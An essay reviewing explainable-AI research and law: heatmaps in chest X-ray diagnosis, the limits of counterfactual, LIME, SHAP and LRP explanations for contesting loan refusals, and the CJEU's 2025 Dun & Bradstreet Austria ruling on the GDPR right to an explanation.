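The heatmaps in the pneumonia example correctly indicated that the model relied on features outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. A faithful explanation is therefore not enough if the reader doesn't recognise what is wrong with the model. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A bright patch over the collarbone, for example, doesn't show that the model is using age. Healthcare Dive also reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased.

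The study used written cases, and its participants were not radiologists, who might have reacted differently to a heatmap that highlighted the bones. Training might help, since people who don't know that models can rely on shortcuts have little reason to look for them. Still, many hospital doctors who are not radiologists would see such heatmaps in practice.

### Why average accuracy can hide over-reliance

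Over-reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. A study that measures only average accuracy can miss it. For example, a doctor who is right 73% of the time alone, and then always follows a model that is right 85% of the time, improves by 12 percentage points but catches none of the model's errors.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, as its discussion of limitations acknowledges. In such cases, anything that makes people agree more with the AI also makes them more accurate. An explanation could do this by helping people judge the advice or merely by making it more persuasive. If the advice were wrong, better judgment would make people more accurate, while greater persuasiveness would make them less so.

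The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. The predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. Because the heatmaps came last, practice may also account for some of it.

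Two of the other studies relied largely on people's opinions of the explanations. In a survey of 97 clinicians, Grad-CAM received high ratings for understandability and trust. In an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, counterfactual images did better than LIME and LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings are useful for designing software, but greater trust is an improvement only if trust in correct predictions rises more than trust in wrong ones.

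### The dispute over individual patients

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued against relying on post-hoc explanations for individual patients because such explanations can give false reassurance. The objection is particularly strong for heatmaps, which show where a network found evidence but not what the evidence was. If the bright area covers the lower left lung, the network may have detected pneumonia there, or it may have responded to a harmless shadow in the same place. A doctor who expects pneumonia will probably assume that the network detected it.

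In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues (2021) made a similar case against legally requiring explanations. Many of the AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared use black-box models, so requiring an explanation currently means requiring a post-hoc one. Such explanations give people the false impression that they understand the model better. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They also doubt that the explanations support accountability.

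Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, revisit such criticisms and defend the need for explanations. An example in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* supports their view. A model for predicting deaths in intensive care used many variables from patients' records, and a closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. The association was real, but the predictions could become wrong if a hospital changed its arrangements for such visits. Clinicians can spot a problem like this because the variable, unlike a patch of pixels, has a name they understand.

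This is a good argument for having clinicians review a model before and during its use, with time to discuss odd results. It does not answer the narrower objection about individual patients. Hatherley and colleagues address the use of heatmaps for individual patients by citing heatmaps that helped radiologists find lung lesions. But an average improvement with a model that works well does not show that clinicians will notice when a model fails, and in Jabbour's experiment they mostly did not recover from the model's errors.

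### Plausible heatmaps for wrong findings

Heatmaps can help even an attentive reader catch an error only if those for wrong findings look different from those for correct ones. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then applied them to new X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

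They summarised each heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies).

E is the chest's share of the attribution divided by its share of the image area. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 1.6. If the attribution is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. For the convolutional network, the median E for Grad-CAM was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong findings.

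The researchers then measured how well E separated correct flags from wrong ones, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared E with the model's own confidence, measured by how far its score was from the threshold. The results for the convolutional network were as follows.

| Site | Concentration on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
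| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

In Hanoi, keeping the half of the flags with the highest confidence reduced the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it only to 50.3%, and doing this at the training hospital slightly increased it.

Combining confidence with heatmap concentration did not help either. At the training hospital, among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, whereas in Hanoi findings with concentrated heatmaps tended to be correct more often. So an error detector that used both measures and was calibrated at the training hospital worked worse in Hanoi than one that ignored the heatmaps. The researchers think much of this reversal reflects which diseases the network flagged at each site.

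Both networks had passed a randomisation test, so their heatmaps depended on what they had learned. This was not enough, Chapagai and colleagues argue, because a confident false alarm results from strong apparent evidence for a disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does in a real case. For the convolutional network, the heatmap values before negative ones are removed add up to a multiple of the class score, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows how the evidence behind the score is distributed across the image, but provides no independent check on the score.

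The measure is crude, because a heatmap over the wrong lung also counts as concentrated on the chest. The study included no human readers, and a radiologist might notice details that E does not capture. But the result still undermines the common rule of thumb that a model is probably right if its heatmap covers a sensible part of the body.

A heatmap explains a model's score but not the threshold for flagging a finding, and some errors came from the threshold. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected only one of 121 cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) because the threshold from the training hospital was wrong for Stanford. The network still ranked X-rays with oedema above others fairly well (AUC 0.83). A doctor who sees heatmaps only for flagged findings would have had nothing to inspect in the other 120 cases. The researchers recommend adjusting thresholds on a sample of local patients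 before a hospital starts using such a model.

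## A refused loan: whether an explanation gives grounds to overturn it

Suppose a loan applicant is sure that she would have repaid. The lender's model refused her request for 1,344, and the lender explains that it would have approved a larger request, for 1,382. These figures come from *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, in which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trained a decision tree on the real-world German Credit dataset and looked for the smallest change to a single feature that would reverse each refusal.

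This advice is easy to follow as recourse. But recourse normally presumes that the refusal was right because the applicant would not have repaid, and that she wants to change her circumstances so that she will repay and get the loan. An applicant who contests the refusal claims that it was wrong on the facts at the time. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, object that recourse takes decisions as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from a system's designers to the people it affects. Contesting a decision is also a burden. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that developers have to show that a model is reliable overall, but the person who contests a decision has to find the error herself.

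### Two meanings of a correct decision

Whether the refusal was wrong depends on the standard. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Freiesleben and colleagues call the decision that matches y normatively correct. The lender can't observe y, so it relies on her features x. Let p(x) be the share of people with those features who repay, and τ the lowest share the lender will accept. The epistemically correct decision is to approve if

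p(x) > τ.

The lender doesn't know p either, and it may have recorded her features wrongly. In practice, it approves the loan if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate of p and x̃ the recorded features.

Suppose the lender's threshold τ is 0.8. If 70% of people with her features repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, even if she herself would have repaid. The lender accepted such errors when it chose the threshold. If 90% repay but the model estimates 75%, the refusal is epistemically incorrect, even if she would have defaulted.

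| Level of challenge | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Normative | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic | Enough people with her true features repay |
| Somewhere contestable | The model leads to a wrong decision about someone similar |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar |

If the lender recorded her features correctly, an epistemic error implies errors at both levels below it, but a normative error doesn't imply an error at any lower level, as the 70% case shows. The normative level ranks highest because repayment is what the lender cares about.

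All these standards are the lender's own. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to the threshold itself and claims of discrimination, which can also be grounds for a challenge. They expect most disputes to be settled by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender should find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles.

### Explanations and common sense

Many people expect an explanation to expose errors because it lets them compare a model with what they know. Selbst and Barocas describe a model for predicting complications from pneumonia that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can tell that something is wrong. In the data, asthma patients did die less often, because they came to hospital earlier and received more intensive treatment.

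Much of Selbst and Barocas's article warns about this use of explanations, though scholars often cite it in support. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor would not have known whether to dismiss the link. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that nobody expected, which are the hardest to judge by intuition. People also make up plausible stories too easily. A well-known classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing about it, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and either version would have sounded convincing. They recommend that developers document why they built a model as they did, since a description of its rules doesn't show whether those rules are justified.

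Freiesleben and colleagues make the best case for intuition by assuming it is correct. They consider three common rules. A counterfactual can conflict with the rule that similar people should get the same decision, LIME's weights can conflict with the rule that a change for the better should not lower someone's chances, and an anchor can conflict with the rule that certain facts are sufficient reason for a decision.

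The applicant's case breaks two of these rules. A difference of 38 should hardly matter, and asking to borrow more should not help. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. This was a good reason to doubt the model, since the tree was right about 68% of test applicants, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. We still don't know whether the tree was wrong about her.

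### Why the error may lie elsewhere

A model with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose the feature x lies between 0 and 1, the true repayment rate is p(x) = x, and the threshold for approval is an estimated rate of 0.5. The model estimates the rate as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so the lender approves everyone with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

| x | True rate | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
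|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | refuse | approve |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 | refuse | approve |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | approve | approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | approve | approve |

An applicant at 0.20 learns that the lender would have approved her at 0.26. If people this similar should get the same decision, then either the refusal at 0.20 or the approval at 0.26 is wrong. In this case the approval is wrong, so her refusal stands.

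A LIME explanation proves even less. Around 0.60 the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true rate rises. LIME reports this slope exactly, which proves that the model is inaccurate, but every decision between 0.50 and 0.70 is still correct. A refusal can also be correct when the slope is wrong. If a model's estimate were 0.4 − x around x = 0.20, its slope would be wrong, but it would estimate her repayment rate exactly and refuse her correctly.

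LIME's slope is evidence of an error only if its line also fits the model closely. If the model's estimate never falls as the feature rises, a falling line can't fit it better than it fits a constant, so the line's mean squared error is at least the variance of its term for that feature. An applicant who receives only the weights can't check whether the line's actual error is smaller than this.

For an applicant at 0.55, "x is between 0.25 and 0.75" is a perfect anchor, because the lender approves everyone in that range. Suppose the lender should refuse anyone with x below 0.5. The two rules then conflict between 0.25 and 0.5, where the lender approves people it should refuse, but its decision at 0.55 is still correct. That decision can be correct despite the conflict only because the applicant doesn't satisfy the rule for refusal. If a refused applicant does satisfy a correct rule for approval,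 her refusal is wrong. She can conclude this from the rule and the refusal without the anchor, though she still has the harder task of proving the rule.

The applicant who asked for 1,344 has a better argument than the general result suggests. If a smaller loan is never riskier and the lender would have been right to approve 1,382, then

p(1,344) ≥ p(1,382) > τ,

and it should have approved her. The lender has to deny that smaller loans are safer or disown the approval. Disowning it costs little, since the lender never made the larger loan.

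### SHAP and LRP

Freiesleben and colleagues treat Shapley values only briefly and don't discuss LRP. They argue that one version, counterfactual Shapley values, relies on predictions for cases too different from the applicant's to establish even that the model is inaccurate for cases like hers. They expect their conclusion to hold for other methods too.

LRP and SHAP scores alone can't show whether a loan refusal was right. LRP computes its scores from the model, and SHAP from the model and other people's features. Neither uses the repayment rate of similar applicants. Suppose a lender requires an estimated 80% chance of repayment and uses one model in two towns with the same mix of applicants. People with the refused applicant's features repay 60% of the time in one town and 90% in the other. LRP and SHAP would each give her the same scores in both towns, but the refusal would be right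 in the first and wrong in the second.

LRP-0 can still support the same weak challenge as LIME. On ReLU networks, the sign of its score for a positive input gives the direction of the local slope, and a slope in the wrong direction indicates that the model is wrong about some applicants like her. SHAP scores and scores from other LRP rules can differ in sign from the slope, so a surprising score from these methods doesn't necessarily mean that the model is wrong about anyone like her.

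### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to overturn a decision. One comes from model multiplicity, the fact that a lender's training procedure could have produced many other models, for instance with another random seed. The lender may have no reason to prefer the one it uses. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of model to similar accuracy on diabetes data. The two models gave different predictions for about 6% of patients.

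If some of these models would approve the applicant and others would refuse her, they can't all be right. The chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her is therefore at least

min(share that approve, share that refuse).

If 60 out of 100 models refuse an applicant and 40 approve her, at least 40 are wrong. This lower bound of 40% measures how unreliable the training procedure is for someone like her. It isn't the chance that her refusal is wrong, because if refusal is correct, the 40 approving models are wrong. The bound can also be low when her complaint seems strongest. If 95 models would approve her and the lender happens to use one of the five that refuse her, the bound is only 5%. Lenders should therefore report both the share of models that approve an applicant and the share that refuse her.

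If equally good models disagree about an application, the applicant may have a different complaint, that the lender has no good reason to let this model decide. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) accepts that such disagreement may give her grounds to question the decision, and notes that it is greatest near the threshold and falls disproportionately on minorities. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) argues that, by the definition it uses, a model from a set of equally good ones can't be arbitrary. But it accepts that a lender may treat people unfairly if it uses one model for very many decisions.

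The applicant can't produce this evidence herself, because doing so requires the lender's training data and procedure. The lender usually can't list every equally good model either, a task that *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls generally intractable, so it has to take a sample. Small samples understate disagreement. If half of all possible models would approve her, two models drawn at random agree half the time, so the estimated bound averages 25% instead of 50%. The lender also decides what to vary between models, and changing only the random seed may hide disagreement that another type of model would reveal. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to draw the sample at random, without regard to the applicant's features.

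### Wrong data about the applicant

A lender's records may contain an outdated employment status, a duplicate credit entry, or a court record belonging to someone with the same name. If the applicant can prove the correct information, and the model approves her once the lender enters it, the lender misjudged her credit risk when it refused the loan. This assumes that the model is right about her corrected record, but a lender that denies this casts doubt on the model it relies on.

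This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, because it concerns her own case and takes one run of the model to check. Explanations are a poor way to find such errors. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in German Credit, and the one the lender chooses may not mention the faulty entry. Attribution can miss it too, as the zero-score model showed. A list of the recorded values is more useful, because the applicant usually knows her own job and debts better than the lender does. Selbst and Barocas note that Wachter and colleagues give only one example of how a counterfactual could help someone contest a decision, and it involves inaccurate or missing data.

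She also needs someone to run the model on the corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues would let applicants test a limited number of inputs of their own choice, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* makes a similar proposal. Lenders care about the limit because they fear that queries will reveal how their model works. Selbst and Barocas warn that people who experiment with a complex model tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits the few results they have seen. That is a danger for someone seeking recourse, but not for an applicant who is only entering her correct income, because she doesn't need to find a rule.

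*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) supports a similar right with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 1 of 11 without access to evidence about the system and in 101 of 109 with at least partial access. Stewart concedes that selection probably explains much of this gap. The partial-access category also partly measures how strong the challengers' case was, because Stewart, who coded all the cases alone, put borderline cases in it if the challengers could make specific, testable claims.

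### Facts the model never received

The model may be right about people with her recorded features and still miss something about her. Suppose 70% of such people repay, but the rate is 90% among those who also have a signed contract for a better-paid job. If the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, the contract should reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and compare it to the drafts and handwritten notes that a student produces when accused of cheating.

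They support it with a theorem: if a lender predicts as well as its information allows, more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works if the lender's threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment, but not for every threshold. Suppose 85% of applicants repay and the threshold is 80%, so the lender approves everyone and 15% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then divides the applicants into two equal groups, with repayment rates of 95% and 75%. The lender now refuses the second group, and 40% of its decisions are wrong, mostly because it refuses people who would have repaid.

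The principle still holds if errors are weighted by their cost. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good customer. If turning away a good customer counts as a loss of 1, the extra evidence cuts the average loss per applicant from 0.6 to 0.475. Extra evidence therefore helps the lender, but it doesn't always reduce the number of unjustified refusals.

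This is the only one of the three kinds of evidence that the applicant can gather without the lender's help. But the lender has no model that includes the contract, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it improves her prospects enough to overturn the refusal. That person will know that applicants submit only what helps them. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that answering every submission could be costly, but say that a lender unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

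### When the lender chooses the explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender and the applicant both want the right decision. A lender loses money when it turns away someone who would have repaid, but it also saves money when nobody challenges its decisions, and it has a strong reason to hide discrimination. Bordt and colleagues call such a context adversarial. In a cooperative context, such as debugging, the person who produces the explanation benefits if it exposes a fault.

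A lender whose interests oppose the applicant's can choose among several defensible explanations without lying. Different methods produce different explanations, and so do repeated runs of the same method. The explanation also depends on the reference data. In a small example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues used SHAP to explain one person's result, first using only that person's group as reference data and then using everyone. Almost all the attribution moved from one feature to the other, although the model was the same.

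Lenders can also choose among models. For a typical person in the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model worked for another that had made the same decision. Whoever controls a model can also make its explanations look harmless.

A regulator could prescribe the explanation method, background data and settings in advance, so that a lender could no longer compare results and pick one. The lender would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues doubt that even an examiner with the source code and training data could object to that choice, because there is no true explanation to compare against and many models are equally reasonable.

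They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. This is good advice when the lender has selected the explanations, but an examiner can still run an attribution method herself to decide what to test, as the researchers did with the horse classifier.

### What an outside auditor needs

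If the lender gives nobody access to the model, applicants could pool their decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many applicants this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and the region of similar people to whom it applies. An auditor receives a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and estimates how many of the explanations are wrong too often within their regions.

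The number of people needed for an audit grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region covers one person in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 contains on average one person who can be used to test the rule. With much less data, any auditing method will fail on some combination of model and explanations.

Anchors on simple tables can cover enough people to be checked. One that Freiesleben and colleagues took from a small decision tree covered 83 of 800 training applicants, so a sample of 100 people would include about ten to whom it applied. Explanations based on slopes can be far harder to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data with d features on three nested spheres. For some people in these data, any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features,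 that is less than one person in a billion.

They conclude that groups of users, including those coordinated by campaigning organisations, can never guarantee that explanations of complex models are trustworthy. A group can still catch a false explanation. If a lender presents a rule as having no exceptions, one applicant who satisfies it but received the opposite decision refutes it. Passing such a check would not prove much, because an explanation can match decisions on similar applications and still mislead.

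This analysis doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP scores don't define a region or a rule for the people in it. An auditor therefore can't confirm the scores from decisions on other applicants and has to recompute them with the model and the same background data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no way to audit the other methods' explanations either unless the auditor has more access to the model, though they leave open how much. Permission just to run the model on chosen inputs would help a great deal, because the auditor could fill even a tiny region with invented applicants, provided they were realistic.

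## A refused phone contract: the explanation owed under EU data protection law

The companies behind an automated refusal hold most of the evidence that could overturn it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to some of that evidence, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what such a company has to explain. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose from a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

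### A high rating and a refusal

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her creditworthiness too low. The customer, identified in the judgment as CK, complained to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

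D&B had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but D&B disclosed nothing further. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying D&B had already done enough, so she turned to Vienna's administrative court.

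The information was probably also false. D&B said its assessment had given CK a particularly high credit rating, yet the operator had relied on D&B's assessment to refuse her a contract for €10 a month. The Vienna court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) thought it highly likely that D&B's account did not match the facts. CK could see the problem only because the account so clearly contradicted the refusal, and she could not have detected a false account that was consistent with it.

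The court asked a university professor what D&B would have to disclose for CK to follow the calculation. The professor listed the data about her that D&B had used, the formula, the number D&B had assigned to each piece of data, and the range of data that would have received the same number. Putting CK's numbers into the formula had to produce the score D&B had actually given her.

The expert also proposed a check against other people's scores, which matters because many formulas would give the right result for one person. D&B would list at least 100 scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated with the same formula. It would document each calculation, or at least 25 chosen by the court, and justify every deviation. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to D&B's systems.

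In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitles people to this much information. It also asked whether they must be able to check that the information is true, and what happens if it contains trade secrets or other people's data.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

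Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask whether a company makes such decisions about them. If it does, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences.

Neither article mentions an explanation, but Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create rights by themselves. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions, only to a general description of how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The explanation dialogues* that France and Hungary avoided the question by writing a right to an explanation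 into national law.

The CJEU's reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's. The court held that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The article therefore contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result in the person's own case.

### When a score is itself a decision

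D&B calculated the score, but the phone operator refused the contract. Credit agencies have argued that Article 22 does not apply to them because another company makes the decision. If they were right, customers could not get an explanation from either company, because the operator does not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to explain it. Blasek (2025) calls this a gap in legal protection.

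The CJEU had paused CK's case until it ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21) in December 2023. In that ruling, it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines how a third party, such as a phone operator, treats the person. The duty to explain therefore falls on the company that calculates the score and knows the model.

Someone still has to show that the score was decisive. A German regional court made this easier in LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). If a business pays for an agency's scores, the court presumes that they largely determined its decision unless there is evidence to the contrary.

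Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has limited when an explanation is owed. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and a lower court ordered the agency to explain it because such scores can lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. The higher court overturned that order in June 2026 because nobody had established that any decision about the man had followed. This is a sensible reading of Article 22, but it is hard on people who don't know that a score affected them, since a shop that doesn't offer them payment by invoice might not say why.

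### What the company has to explain

Under the 2025 judgment, a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to obtain the result. The explanation must make clear which data the company used and, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. It must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and a company must meet it even if its model is complicated.

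The CJEU suggested that the explanation could tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which the Vienna court might find sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary from the CDBF, describes this as a good method and cites Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's article on counterfactuals.

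The judgment gives CK more limited help in checking whether D&B told the truth. She has a separate right to see the data D&B holds about her, so she can look for errors. If the profile that led to the refusal differs from the one D&B showed her, she can demand the real one, and D&B must explain why the two results differ. But she is not entitled to everything the expert thought necessary for checking the explanation.

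If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as a first step, since consumers still cannot obtain the weighting of their data directly from an agency. That limitation is real, but a short explanation suits CK, and an authority with the formula and the comparison cases could carry out the expert's check, which she could hardly do alone. However, this check depends on someone bringing a dispute and on the authority having the expertise to examine the model.

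### Three explanations of the same refusal

An invented example shows how well SHAP, LRP and a counterfactual meet these requirements. Suppose an agency gives each of four facts about CK a value between 0 and 100 and averages them, and the operator refuses anyone who scores below 50. CK scores 40, and the average customer has a value of 60 for each fact. The agency could truthfully tell every customer, whatever their score, that it weights the four facts equally.

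| Fact about CK | Value | SHAP score | LRP-0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 20 | −10 | 5 |
| Age | 70 | +2.5 | 17.5 |
| District | 40 | −5 | 10 |
| Previous contracts | 30 | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | | −20 | 40 |

SHAP accounts for the 20 points by which CK falls short of the average customer. LRP-0 accounts for the 40 points she has, so all its scores are positive and nothing seems to count against her. Both lists are correct, but a customer who received only the LRP list could reasonably wonder why the operator had refused her.

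Now suppose that less than two years at an address is worth 20 and two to five years is worth 60. The agency could then tell CK that two years at her current address would have been enough, because her score would have been (60 + 70 + 40 + 30) / 4 = 50.

Both attribution lists identify the data this simple model used, but on other models SHAP can assign zero to a feature that decided the outcome, or a nonzero value to one the model did not use. The counterfactual includes only the fact it changes. None of the three can replace a plain list of the data used in the calculation.

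SHAP shows which data raised or lowered the agency's score for CK relative to the average, which is useful if the explanation names the average as its baseline. An LRP explanation likewise needs to name its rule, because another rule may reverse the sign of an input's contribution on a nonlinear model. Neither method shows how the agency turned a year at an address into a value of 20. An image heatmap would not help, since the inputs are facts in a record.

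Only the counterfactual directly shows, in one sentence, how changed data would affect the result. From the SHAP score of −10, CK might work out that an average value for her address would have been enough, but not how many years that average is. If the model's inputs interact, even this inference could be wrong.

The counterfactual also depends on the operator's threshold of 50, which the agency may not know. The agency can calculate how two years at the address would change the score, but it may need the operator to confirm that the new score would have been enough to get the contract.

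### What "actually applied" can mean

The judgment does not discuss post-hoc explanation methods. The words "actually applied" clearly exclude an account that contradicts the real assessment, as D&B's seems to have done, but it is less clear whether they also exclude an account that only approximates the assessment.

The CJEU suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result, which would describe the model's behaviour without describing its internal steps. This counts against a strict reading of the law, under which a company would have to describe the model's own calculation. An agency that averages four values can do this in a sentence, but an exact description of a large neural network would run to millions of multiplications, and the CJEU has ruled out long descriptions of every step. Since complexity is no excuse either, the strict reading would require a company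 using such a network to switch to a readable model, a conclusion the CJEU did not draw.

On a more plausible reading, a company may describe the model's behaviour as long as the description is true of the model it used. A counterfactual easily meets this requirement. LIME meets it least easily, because its explanation comes from a substitute model that the company didn't apply to the customer.

It is harder to say whether SHAP and LRP describe the procedure actually applied to CK. SHAP runs the real model, but mostly on mixtures of CK's data and other people's. LRP comes closer because it traces CK's own assessment, but the person producing the explanation chooses the rule for tracing it. Either method can support a true statement about the model, such as "compared with the average customer, your address lowered your score by ten points".

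The Vienna expert's check is useful for testing a formula but poor for testing SHAP. Because of completeness, exact SHAP scores would reproduce CK's score even if they hid an important feature. Comparing CK's result with those of 100 other people usually wouldn't help either, because SHAP scores reveal too little about the other results. An authority that recalculated the SHAP scores with the agency's model would confirm the calculation, but not that SHAP was the right way to explain the refusal.

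### What legal experts made of SHAP

State and colleagues asked specialists in AI and law what they thought of such explanations. They invented a case in which a bank's automated system decides on a credit application, and presented several kinds of explanation for the decision. These included SHAP scores and contrastive explanations, which describe a similar applicant with a different outcome. Nine experts completed an online questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six follow-up interviews. They drew themes from the answers rather than testing a prior hypothesis.

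The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legality were mixed, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts valued an explanation's usefulness for exercising the customer's rights, and this strongly influenced whether they thought it complied. The CJEU applies much the same standard.

The study also discusses the conflict of interest between a bank that chooses an explanation and a customer who receives it. It recommends that lawyers examine whether customers should be able to contest the explanation itself. CK's experience supports this, since she first complained about a refusal and then fought a long court battle over the explanation.

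Nine hand-picked experts cannot show what the legal profession thinks, and some of their difficulties may have come from how the researchers presented the scores. The study covered only methods that work on any kind of model, which excludes LRP. Still, the participants knew the law and had time to study the explanations, which most refused customers would find harder to understand.

### After the judgment

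The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court, and the Vienna court does not appear to have published a final ruling in CK's case. The Austrian data protection authority acted quickly, however, and told credit agencies in a March 2025 circular to expect a high standard for explanations (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said that an explanation had to address the individual case and that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough. It also warned that violations could lead to fines.

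Later that year it applied the standard to a man who had been refused an energy contract. He had received an email welcoming him as a new customer and, within the same minute, another refusing him because of his credit score. The supplier, which handled up to 10,000 applications a month, argued that the refusal had not affected him significantly because he had found another contract, but that contract was on worse terms. The credit agency argued that it had only supplied information and that how it calculated the score was a trade secret.

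The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) ordered both companies to disclose within four weeks which of his data entered the score and the mathematical and statistical principles behind it. They also had to explain how important each input was and how it influenced the result, in terms an average person could understand. This last requirement is close to a definition of attribution. A SHAP list with a clear baseline could help meet it, but would not disclose the principles of the calculation.

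The man had also threatened to sue over incorrect or incomplete data. The agency treated this as a request for correction, reviewed his score manually and improved it. This happened well before he had an adequate explanation of the original score.

Other agencies have lost similar cases. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports on one that denied making automated decisions. The court found that its score calculations counted as automated decisions because other companies relied heavily on them.

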